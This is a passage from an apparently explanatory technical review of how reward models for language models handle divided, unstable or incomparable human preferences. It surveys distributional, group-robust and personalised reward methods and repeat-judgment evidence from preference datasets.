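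The sceptic can reply that the blur is larger between two professions than between two salaries. That is plausible, but rest, time and information should then reduce the blur, and a musician who has tried both careers, slept well and thought about the choice for a year may still be undecided. The sceptic could insist that a ranking exists which no amount of thought would uncover, but the musician's choices would not depend on that ranking, so we could not learn it from scores fitted to those choices.

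An opposite objection is that people compare very different values all the time. Walasek and Brown discuss an example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. A pregnant patient has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises the chance of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Nobody would hesitate to treat her, and Baron takes this to show that the two outcomes have a common measure. Walasek and Brown answer that simple rules can produce the same choice without a common measure. The example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any sensible exchange rate between the two risks favours treatment, so a person can choose at once without settling on one. The musician's choice is difficult because some sensible rates favour the law and others favour the clarinet.

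### Four sources of an even vote

The table below is a hypothetical example. In each row, an unlimited number of people, all of the type described, must choose between the only two options, a and b. The opposed camps are the same size, nobody misclicks, anyone picking at random is equally likely to pick a or b, and torn people share no tie-breaker. If passing is allowed, people pass whenever they rank neither option above the other. The improvement to a is noticeable, but too small to change the mind of anyone who is torn or firmly prefers b.

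| Source of the 50:50 vote | Fitted score gap | Repeat agreement | Willing to pass? | Vote after a improves slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent people who pick at random each time | 0 | about 50% | yes | 100:0 |
| Two firmly opposed camps | 0 | 100% | no | 50:50 |
| Torn people who decide afresh each time | 0 | about 50% | yes | 50:50 |
| Torn people who settle arbitrarily and stick to it | 0 | 100% | yes, until they settle | 50:50 |

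It is easy to imagine someone who is torn between two universities, tosses a coin, goes to one of them and names that one whenever they are asked again. If asked about a slightly improved version of the other university, they would treat it as the same question and give the same answer.

Asking people the same question repeatedly separates variation within each person from variation between people, but incomparability can produce either kind. People who are torn between two options and decide afresh each time look indifferent. If they instead stick to an arbitrary choice, they look like opposed camps, and a researcher who had only repeated forced choices would report a disagreement, even though none of them ranked one option above the other to begin with.

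Letting people pass identifies the opposed camps, and slightly improving option a identifies the indifferent people. Together with repetition, these two tests distinguish all four rows.

Repeat agreement is even harder to interpret in real populations, because they mix different kinds of people. A rate of 75% could mean that half the people are decided and always answer the same way, while the other half are torn and choose at random. It could also mean that everyone has a favourite and picks it about 85% of the time, because two answers then match with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or roughly 75%.

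### Misreading a gap near zero

When people are indifferent between two answers, the answers are equally good, it doesn't matter which one a user gets, and any small advantage should decide between them. A developer who finds a score gap near zero will naturally draw these conclusions.

When users split into two opposed camps that care equally strongly, "equally good" may be a fair summary of the average, but no individual user finds the two answers equally good. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, half the users get the one they like less.

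Some torn people decide afresh each time they are asked. Reading their lack of a ranking as equal value is a mistake. If the two answers were equal in value, a slightly better version of one would settle the matter, and these people would not accept that it does. The same is true of torn people who have settled arbitrarily on one answer, but a careful developer might also mistake their arbitrary choices for considered preferences. After repeating the questions and finding perfect consistency, the developer might conclude that half the users have a considered preference for a, and build a personalised chatbot on that basis.

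Training can make these misreadings matter, since a weak penalty for drift magnifies small score gaps. Suppose two answers are otherwise tied, but the reward model has learned from other comparisons to give a clear layout a small bonus. The trained model may then write the answer with the clearer layout almost every time. Indifferent users benefit from the better layout. In a divided population, one camp almost always gets the answer it likes less. Users torn between careers in law and the clarinet get a recommendation decided by layout.

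## Training experiments with a known hidden cause of disagreement

Ordinary preference records rarely show why choices conflict, so researchers can create the conflict themselves. They decide what will influence the choices, hide it from the reward model, and compare the fitted scores with the utilities they started from. Siththaranjan and colleagues posted an early set of such experiments in 2023 and published it in 2024.

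### A hidden coin flip

The simplest test uses options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The reward model receives the winner of each comparison but not the result of the coin flip.

Expected utility rises steadily from 0 to 1 across the options, because the coin doesn't change their average values. Option 0.9, for example, is worth 1.8 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.9. But the average win rate, or Borda score, falls where options start to depend on the coin. Option 0.79 beats everything below it, and on tails it also beats all the coin-dependent options, so its score is 0.79 + 0.1 = 0.89. Option 0.9 beats everything below it on heads, but on tails it loses to the fixed options and ties with the other coin-dependent ones, so its score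 is ½(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.50. Even option 1, which has the highest expected utility, scores only 0.55, the same as option 0.45.

The fitted scores closely followed the Borda curve, as the theorem predicts, rather than expected utility. The options with the highest average value therefore ranked in the middle.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

An option that is always mediocre can get the same single score as one that is excellent or worthless depending on the coin flip. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a distribution of utilities for each option.

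In the mean-and-variance version, option a gets a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a). When someone chooses a over b, the loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the votes. With standard deviations of 2, it predicts 64%.

The categorical version uses a fixed list of utility values, u₁ to uₙ, and gives each option a probability of having each value. The loss is then

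−log Σᵢ Σⱼ P(uᵢ | a) P(uⱼ | b) w(i,j),

where w(i,j) is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is smaller. The language-model experiments used ten values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

Either version gives a measure of how much hidden context matters across a dataset:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²]),

where the variance and the mean are taken over options. If r² is close to 1, differences between the options explain nearly all the variation in utility. Collecting more data does not necessarily narrow the distributions, because they represent conflict between choices and not a shortage of them.

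In the coin test, the model correctly gave wide distributions to the options above 0.8. But both losses treat the two utilities in a comparison as independent, as if each option had its own coin. Options 1 and 0.9 share a coin, so option 1 wins on heads and ties on tails, which gives it 75% of the votes. Separate coins would give it 62.5%, so even a model with the correct distribution for every option would get this vote wrong. The same problem arises when one taste affects several answers.

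### Two criteria in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful in half of its comparisons, and which was less harmful in the other half.

In the original data, a reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were harmless requests and most in the other half were not. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. The conflict in the final dataset is partly artificial, so the experiment can show how a reward model behaves when the criterion is hidden, but not how often it is hidden in practice.

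The reward model was a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. One test used 187 pairs, each with a harmful and a safe answer to the same request, and counted how often the model scored the harmful answer higher. Another measured how often its scores agreed with human choices about helpfulness on ordinary requests.

| Model and scoring rule | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
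|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by low quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by low quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

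The single-score model trained on both criteria scored the harmful answer higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. The two distributional models did slightly worse when the researchers used their means. They improved on the single score only when the researchers scored each answer by its 1% quantile, the value that its utility has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. Suppose a harmful answer does well on one criterion and badly on the other, so it has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −1.33, compared with 0.03 for the safe answer.

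This rule worked here because a wide distribution was often a sign of danger. If readers just have different tastes in poems, the same rule favours the poem that nobody dislikes. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

The r² measure did detect the mixture. For the mean-and-variance model, it was 0.89 on helpfulness data, 0.77 on harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the categorical model, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A value of 0.53 could therefore mean one criterion or two, depending on the model. To interpret an r² value, developers need a comparable dataset known to have only one criterion, which they often won't have.

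### How a minority loses its influence

A wide distribution shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who is on which side. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied how a single score affects each group as one group grows. GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators, following instructions that gave each group different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

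| Majority to minority in training | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's choices occurred while the majority was still only modestly larger. When the majority was twice the minority's size, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss would.

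The paper's alternative, the method mentioned earlier that serves the worst-off group, finds the groups with a version of expectation-maximisation. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed every simulated annotator in the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. For the two groups in the table, the model trained on the 10:1 single reward won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. The model trained with the new method won 57.5% and 60.0%, respectively.

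So the majority did not have to give anything up, although the test used only 50 prompts. A smaller experiment with film reviews suggests one way this can happen. In it, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and did not care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. Training with the single reward produced positive but long reviews, and the new method produced short positive ones. This worked because one review can be both short and positive, whereas no single answer can satisfy two flatmates who disagree about whether to sleep with the window open.

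### A separate reward for each person

A personalised reward model avoids the need for one answer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a network called an encoder, which takes a few of a person's comparisons and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. The reward r(a,z) then depends on both the answer and the person. More precisely, the encoder produces a normal distribution for z. For each choice of a over b, the loss is

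−log σ(r(a,z) − r(b,z)) + cD,

where σ is the logistic function, D measures how far the distribution of z is from a standard normal one, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

To build test data, the researchers took answers that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One simulated user always chose the more helpful answer and another always chose the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which these users disagreed, which almost guarantees that a single score will be right about half the time. With GPT-2 as the language model, the ordinary reward model predicted 49.8% of choices, distributional preference learning 49.6% and the personalised model 74.7%. With four types of user, who sometimes agreed, the figures were 53.5%, 52.9% and 61.5%. Distributional preference learning could not do much better than the ordinary model on this test because it gives every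 user the same distribution.

Personalised rewards need a common scale before a language model can train on them, since one person's scores may span 1 point and another's 50. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the estimated probability that the person would prefer the answer to others in the data, which is the person's own Borda score. This makes training more stable but discards information about how much the person cares.

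The personalised model can also end up behaving like an ordinary one. Kim and Kim (2026) repeated the tests with Llama-3 models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With four types of user, the encoder produced the same z for everyone at every penalty strength they tried. The reward network could ignore z because it could predict choices fairly well from the answers alone, and the encoder could reduce the penalty D to zero by giving everyone the same standard normal distribution. With the larger Llama-3 model, the personalised model's accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary reward model.

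Their remedy uses an imaginary opposite of each user, whose choices are all reversed. Let μ and μ′ be the means of z for the user and the opposite. The training loss gains the term

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The term is 1 if the encoder ignores the choices and produces the same mean for both users, and 0 if the means point in opposite directions. A companion term keeps the spread of z the same for both, because reversing someone's choices should not make them more or less certain. With these and two other changes to the network, accuracy rose to 62.2%, for less than 1% more computing time.

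The gain was much smaller with two types of user, from 62.6% for an ordinary reward model to 63.7%. The 62.6% baseline is far above the 50% that Poddar and colleagues reported for the same kind of data, which suggests the two tests contained different mixes of pairs. The large advantage in the earlier test depended heavily on keeping only the pairs that divided the users.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use a simpler design. A language model learns a set of features φ that all users share, and each user h gets a list of weights w on them:

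r(a,h) = φ(a) · w(h).

For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten choices from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices in a prompt, though newer models may do better.

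The researchers took an ordinary reward model, trained without a record of who made each choice, and fitted new weights to its internal features for each user. This did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Pooling users' choices had affected the features as well as the final score, so adding personal weights afterwards could not recover what was lost. On data with four user types, the reward-feature model scored 61.6%, almost the same as the 61.5% that Poddar and colleagues had reported on similar data.

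### Matching the vote without knowing who voted

Another approach keeps several rewards but needs no record of who made each choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting a weighted set of reward functions so that the share of total weight on functions ranking a above b matches the share of annotators who chose a. If 63% of annotators chose a, functions with about 63% of the total weight should rank it higher.

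They prove that a few rewards can be enough, since the number needed to reach an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add rewards one at a time, fitting each new one to the part of the vote that the earlier ones don't explain.

Tests of the method used three datasets with human votes and a fourth in which reward models supplied the votes. On held-out prompts, two to four rewards matched the vote shares better than any single ranking could, and the gains levelled off at around six rewards. The rewards also differed from one another. On MultiPref, where the average majority was only 63%, some pairs tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

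One weakness of the baseline is that a single ranking predicts that a 63–37 vote will be 100–0, for a squared error of 0.137. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities, and a score gap of 0.53 predicts that vote exactly. The next stage of training provides a stronger reason to keep several rewards. At β = 10, training on a gap of 0.53 multiplies the odds in favour of answer a by about 200. If developers instead train one language model on each reward and pick among the models in proportion to the weights, minority answers can still appear.

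Halpern and colleagues accept that their rewards may not correspond to real groups, because many different populations would produce the same votes. Even when the rewards match the votes on pairs of answers, the share of rewards that rank each answer first among three or more may still be wrong.

### A changing criterion or a different person

In these experiments, the researchers either simulated the people or did not know who had made each choice.

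| Experiment | Source of the choices | Record of who chose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | a formula | no |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | human annotators and GPT-3.5 | no |
| MaxMin-RLHF | GPT-4, a sentiment classifier and a length rule | yes |
| Personalised models with an encoder | mostly rules applied to GPT-4's scores | yes |
| Reward features | rules about the text, and reward models trained on human choices | yes |
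| Matching vote shares | human annotators, and reward models in one dataset | no |

Methods that use pooled votes, with no record of who made each choice, cannot distinguish one person changing criteria from different people using different criteria. In the helpfulness experiment, the criterion was assigned to each comparison rather than to a person, so the r² value would be the same if one annotator had switched between the two criteria.

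Methods that track individual users could do better. Barreto and colleagues describe a choice between two answers, the first of which wins 51% of the votes. If a developer doesn't know the user, the best strategy is to always give the first answer, which matches the user's choice 51% of the time. If 51% of users always choose the first answer and the rest always choose the second, knowing which group a user belongs to raises this to 100%. But if every user picks the first answer 51% of the time, knowing the user doesn't help. An improvement from personalisation is therefore evidence that some differences between people persist across choices.

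A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. In Kim and Kim's test, the older personalised model did no better than a single score, even though the simulated users never changed their criterion. A developer who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that people were choosing inconsistently. A developer could also mistake a temporary mood for a stable preference. If all of a person's choices come from one afternoon, the encoder may learn the person's mood that afternoon, which would improve predictions for the same afternoon.

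Barreto and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of variation mathematically. They bound the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss in the whole population. With many raters, the bound is roughly

√(2g(W/n + B)/m),

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons each one makes, and g depends only on the level of confidence required. W is the average variance of the loss within a rater, and B is the variance of average loss between raters. If W is 0.09 and B is 0.01, going from 10 comparisons per rater to 100 lowers W/n + B from 0.019 to 0.011, and no number of further comparisons can bring it below 0.01. Only more raters can reduce the effect of B. But W does not isolate changes of mind. It also includes differences between easy and hard questions, so it can be large for someone whose criterion never changes.

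A direct test would simulate and compare both towns from the earlier restaurant example, one with fixed criteria and one with changing criteria, but none of these experiments does this. MaxMin-RLHF also assigns each person to a single group, so someone who chooses a restaurant by price 60% of the time and by quiet 40% of the time would probably join the price group. The choices they based on quiet would then look like mistakes.

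The simulations also don't include anyone who finds two options incomparable. The simulated users follow scores or rules that rank almost every pair. Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the users were indecisive from their test data, because such pairs would not show how the users differed.

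## What human-feedback records show about variation between and within people

Researchers have to work out how much of the conflict in real feedback is between people and how much is within each person, because nobody designed it in advance.

### Splitting a vote in two

Suppose everyone must choose between a and b. Let pᵢ be the chance that person i chooses a on a given occasion, and let p̄ be the mean of pᵢ across people, which is a's expected share of the vote. If we count a choice of a as 1 and a choice of b as 0, the variance of one answer from a randomly drawn person is

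p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Var(pᵢ) is the variation between people, and the last term is the average variation within a person. The three populations below all vote 50:50, so the total variance is 0.25 for each.

| Population | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|
| Half always choose a, half always choose b | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half choose a 80% of the time, half choose it 20% of the time | 0.09 | 0.16 |
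| Everyone chooses a 50% of the time | 0 | 0.25 |

One answer per person is enough to measure only the total variation. Separating variation between people from variation within people requires asking people the same question more than once, as in Saravanan and colleagues' method. If person i chooses the first of two options with probability pᵢ both times, and the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the two answers differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The within-person variation is then half the share of people who change their answer.

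### Several people, one answer each

In many preference datasets, only one person judges each pair, so we can't estimate p̄ for individual pairs. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously come with only combined labels. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five scored the answers in each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2.

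The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different answers, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

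| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One way of refusing or another | 20% | 0% |

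Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste, not mistakes. This is plausible for one pair of answers, 53 and 356 words long, to the question of whether gold or silver makes a better gift. But each annotator judged that pair only once, and the same person might prefer the shorter answer at work and the longer one on a quiet evening. The researchers also judged the causes of disagreement themselves, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

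The share of divided pairs can't show whether annotators have lasting disagreements, because a few votes per pair will often conflict even if everyone has the same favourite. Suppose everyone prefers the same answer and picks it 88% of the time. Four annotators would then split on about 40% of pairs, which is close to the MultiPref figure. This calculation ignores ties, but it shows that a small amount of within-person variation can produce that many splits.

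The reward models trained on these data did not distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on. One kind of model predicted scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. When trained on combined scores, it scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart if annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 if they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 if most of them considered the answers tied.

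Bradley–Terry models did no better, even when trained on every individual vote. Small score gaps didn't reliably identify divided pairs. If we draw one strongly divided pair and one other pair at random, the divided pair has the smaller gap only 44% of the time in MultiPref and 49% of the time in HelpSteer2. Averaging alone doesn't explain this failure, since it would give an evenly divided pair a gap of zero. The models couldn't predict from the text which answers would divide people.

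### Disagreement depends on the menu

People can only disagree about the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to affirm their faith, while others would want secular comfort. If both answers offered are secular, the two groups may vote the same way.

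The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how often this might happen. For each of 20 everyday requests, participants chose among four answers. Two expressed opposite values, such as traditional and secular ones, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers were almost all on the secular side, and favoured self-expression over security. When a model wrote four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

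Lasting disagreement explains only part of the spread in people's choices. Each participant's score on a value is an average over a handful of choices, so even people who picked at random would get a range of scores centred on "balanced". But the narrow range of the models' answers doesn't depend on how stable participants' choices were, and because of it, ordinary preference data may understate the differences between people.

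The same group used the wider menus to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, which is enough for a rough estimate of p̄. Separating the variance between people from the variance within them would still require asking some of those people to judge the same answers again.

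### Following people across conversations

Researchers collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023 and published it in 2024. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, wrote their own opening prompts and rated answers from up to four language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The ratings can show whether a person rewards the same features from one conversation to the next, but not how much two people disagree about the same pair of answers, because participants didn't share a set of prompts.

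In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed ratings from 1,396 of the participants. For each feature of an answer, such as its length, they estimated how much the weight people gave it varied between participants and between conversations with the same participant. This is the same split as in the panel version of mixed logit.

The effect of length varied the most between people. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals was rated 0.23 standard deviations higher, but the standard deviation of this effect across people was 0.17. If the effects follow a normal distribution, roughly one person in eleven rates shorter answers higher. Consistent with this variation, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

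For most of the 12 features, however, the weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. People's preferences may still be stable, since someone may always want a long answer about a political controversy and a short one about a recipe. Variation across different questions therefore includes more than the within-person term for a single question.

A developer would struggle to use the lasting differences. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, and the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. In simulations with real differences of the estimated size, the correlation for length was 0.04, because six conversations per person are too few. No kind of personal information raised the accuracy of predicted choices by more than 0.13 percentage points, from a base of 65.8%. A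 better model of the pooled ratings, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. The evidence for lasting differences also depends on the statistical model, since a method with weaker assumptions gave a range for length that included zero.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences from 2023 were still useful two years later. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants and had them compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot had learned from each participant's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's ratings pooled. Participants preferred the personal version's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled version's in 28.5%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They preferred a generic model's in 22.0%. After longer conversations, the personal and pooled versions came first about equally often, though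 the personal one still scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

When participants saw the description of a good AI system they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Rereading their own words may have encouraged them to agree. A person can also hold the same general priorities for years and still change which of two answers they prefer.

### The same question twice

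Feedback data rarely include the same person judging the same item twice. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that existing benchmarks for generated text contain no data on how often human judges agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy had already noted the same gap in research on language annotation, and argued that studies should report this self-agreement alongside the usual figures on agreement between annotators.

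*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one exception. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal memories and the other without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. After three days, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. These repeats excluded pairs they had first rated about the same.

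| First answer | Same side after three days | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If a person chooses one side with probability p, two independent answers from that person match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8 or 0.2. The within-person term is then 0.16, as in the middle row of the first table. A mixture of firm choices and coin tosses could produce the same figures. In an evenly divided population, a within-person term of 0.16 would be nearly two thirds of the total variance.

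We shouldn't apply that fraction to other datasets. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the plausible range for repeat agreement is about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a p between roughly 0.69 and 0.88. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons come from only ten people. A gap as large as the one between strong and slight preferences would occur by chance about one time in six. And since everyone judged their own queries, the study has no estimate of variation between people to compare with the 0.16.

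The calculation also counts every change as a reversal, including a move from "slightly better" to "about the same." In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of the second answers were ties, only about ten or eleven of the 75 choices would have switched sides. Agreement among the choices that picked a side both times would then be 83%, and p would be about 0.9. Memory could bias the result in the other direction if participants repeated answers they remembered.

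A reward model can predict a person's choices more often than the person repeats them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, and compares this with the 73.9% repeat rate. But a repeat rate of 73.9% implies that people choose the answer they lean towards about 85% of the time, so a model that always knew which way they leaned would be right about 85% of the time. A person's earlier answer is a less accurate predictor because it is sometimes the one they were less likely to choose.

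Other repeat measurements are smaller or less direct. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, one participant returned to their own conversation weeks later and matched 60% of their earlier pairwise choices. The same person matched 64% of other participants' choices when trying to predict them. In PRISM-X, participants both rated and ranked the four chatbots within a single session, and the two methods gave the same winner 68.8% of the time. This shows how much an answer can depend on its format, but it isn't a retest, because the question changed and almost no time passed.

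Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which someone had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points. One participant said "Hello" to a chatbot three times, got the same standard greeting back each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues read the first case as showing no real preference, and the second as showing a preference formed on the spot. But ratings can also change when preferences don't, because PRISM showed up to four answers side by side. The same greeting may have looked dull next to one set of answers and excellent next to another.

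Careful, experienced judges can also be inconsistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's role in the story, then repeated the task after gaps of five weeks to ten months. The episode boundaries stayed much the same, but agreement on the labels was low, at 0.17 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The study covers only one person choosing among seven labels, and choosing between two chatbot answers may well be easier.

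AI judges are also inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three language models judge the same pairs of conversations three times each. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

People who answer inconsistently can still produce a stable total. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, results from random halves of the data agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. If everyone independently chose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, only about 52% would give the same answer twice, but A's share in a vote of 10,000 people would fall within one percentage point of 60% about 19 times out of 20. A reproducible reward score is therefore not evidence that anyone has a lasting preference.

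### What developers remove before training

Much of the evidence about weak or divided preferences is removed before a reward model is trained. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 821 judgments after quality checks, of which 148 were ties. It then dropped slight preferences because they were less repeatable, which left 291 pairs, or 35% of the judgments. This filtering is reasonable if the goal is a clear test, but it makes the remaining participants look more decided than they were.

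Dropping ties also widens the score gap, as dropping torn people's answers did in the earlier example. In one condition of that study, the chatbot was instructed to use personal memories wherever possible. Participants preferred the answer without memories 49.3% of the time, preferred the one with memories 34.6% of the time, and found the two about the same 16.2% of the time. The fitted gap is 0.35 without the ties and 0.30 if each tie counts as half a win for each side, a convention that Halpern and colleagues mention.

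Majority labels have a larger effect. If 80% of choices go to a and five annotators judge the pair, their majority will favour a 94% of the time. Training on majority labels therefore doubles the expected gap, from about 1.4 to 2.8. Some developers go further and drop the most disputed pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so it had about 10,000 pairs, compared with the 12,000 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues analysed.

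Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, filtering would change the averages much less. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

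Developers could use the discarded information instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-variance model that treats ties, slight preferences and strong preferences as separate outcomes. On MultiPref, it predicted preferences with 66% accuracy, the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. It also ranked a strongly divided pair as more divisive than another pair 62% of the time. The original version, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, scored 53% and 55% on these two measures. The newer model also allowed for correlation between the two answers' scores, so the extra labels may not explain all of the improvement.

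### Reasons for changing an answer

A person may change their answer for several reasons, and most feedback records don't show which one applies. One possibility is that they didn't read carefully. Attention checks remove some of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass the checks and judge clear-cut items reliably.

The person may also have changed their mind, in which case both answers express real preferences. Asking a third time would help distinguish a change of mind from random variation. If people choose afresh each time with a fixed pᵢ, those whose first two answers differed are equally likely to repeat the first or the second. People who have changed their minds should mostly repeat the second. None of these preference studies reports such a test.

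Indifference and incomparability are harder to separate, since both can make someone choose differently on different days. As discussed earlier, telling them apart requires a slightly improved version of one answer, and these studies repeated their questions without one. The "about the same" button doesn't help much either, because someone torn between two answers may press it for lack of a better option.

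## Choice experiments in which people may decline to choose

Some experiments let people put off a choice, leave it to a coin or say that they don't know. These options can reveal hesitation that a forced choice would record as a preference. They can also attract people who are careless, indifferent or fond of gambling, so the value of each experiment depends on how well it rules those people out.

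### What would count as evidence

Robert Aumann's 1962 theory keeps the other conditions of expected utility theory but drops completeness. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise it with a set U of utility functions, all belonging to one person. The person ranks option p at least as high as option q only if

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U.

If some of the functions favour p and others favour q, the person ranks neither above the other.

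Suppose someone is unsure how much risk to accept, so that U contains both u(x) = x and u(x) = √x. We offer them a choice between a coin toss for £100 and a sum of cash. The toss is worth £50 under the first function and £25 under the second. The person therefore takes the toss over £20 and takes £60 over the toss, but cannot rank the toss against any sum between £25 and £50, so raising the cash from £30 to £40 does not settle the choice.

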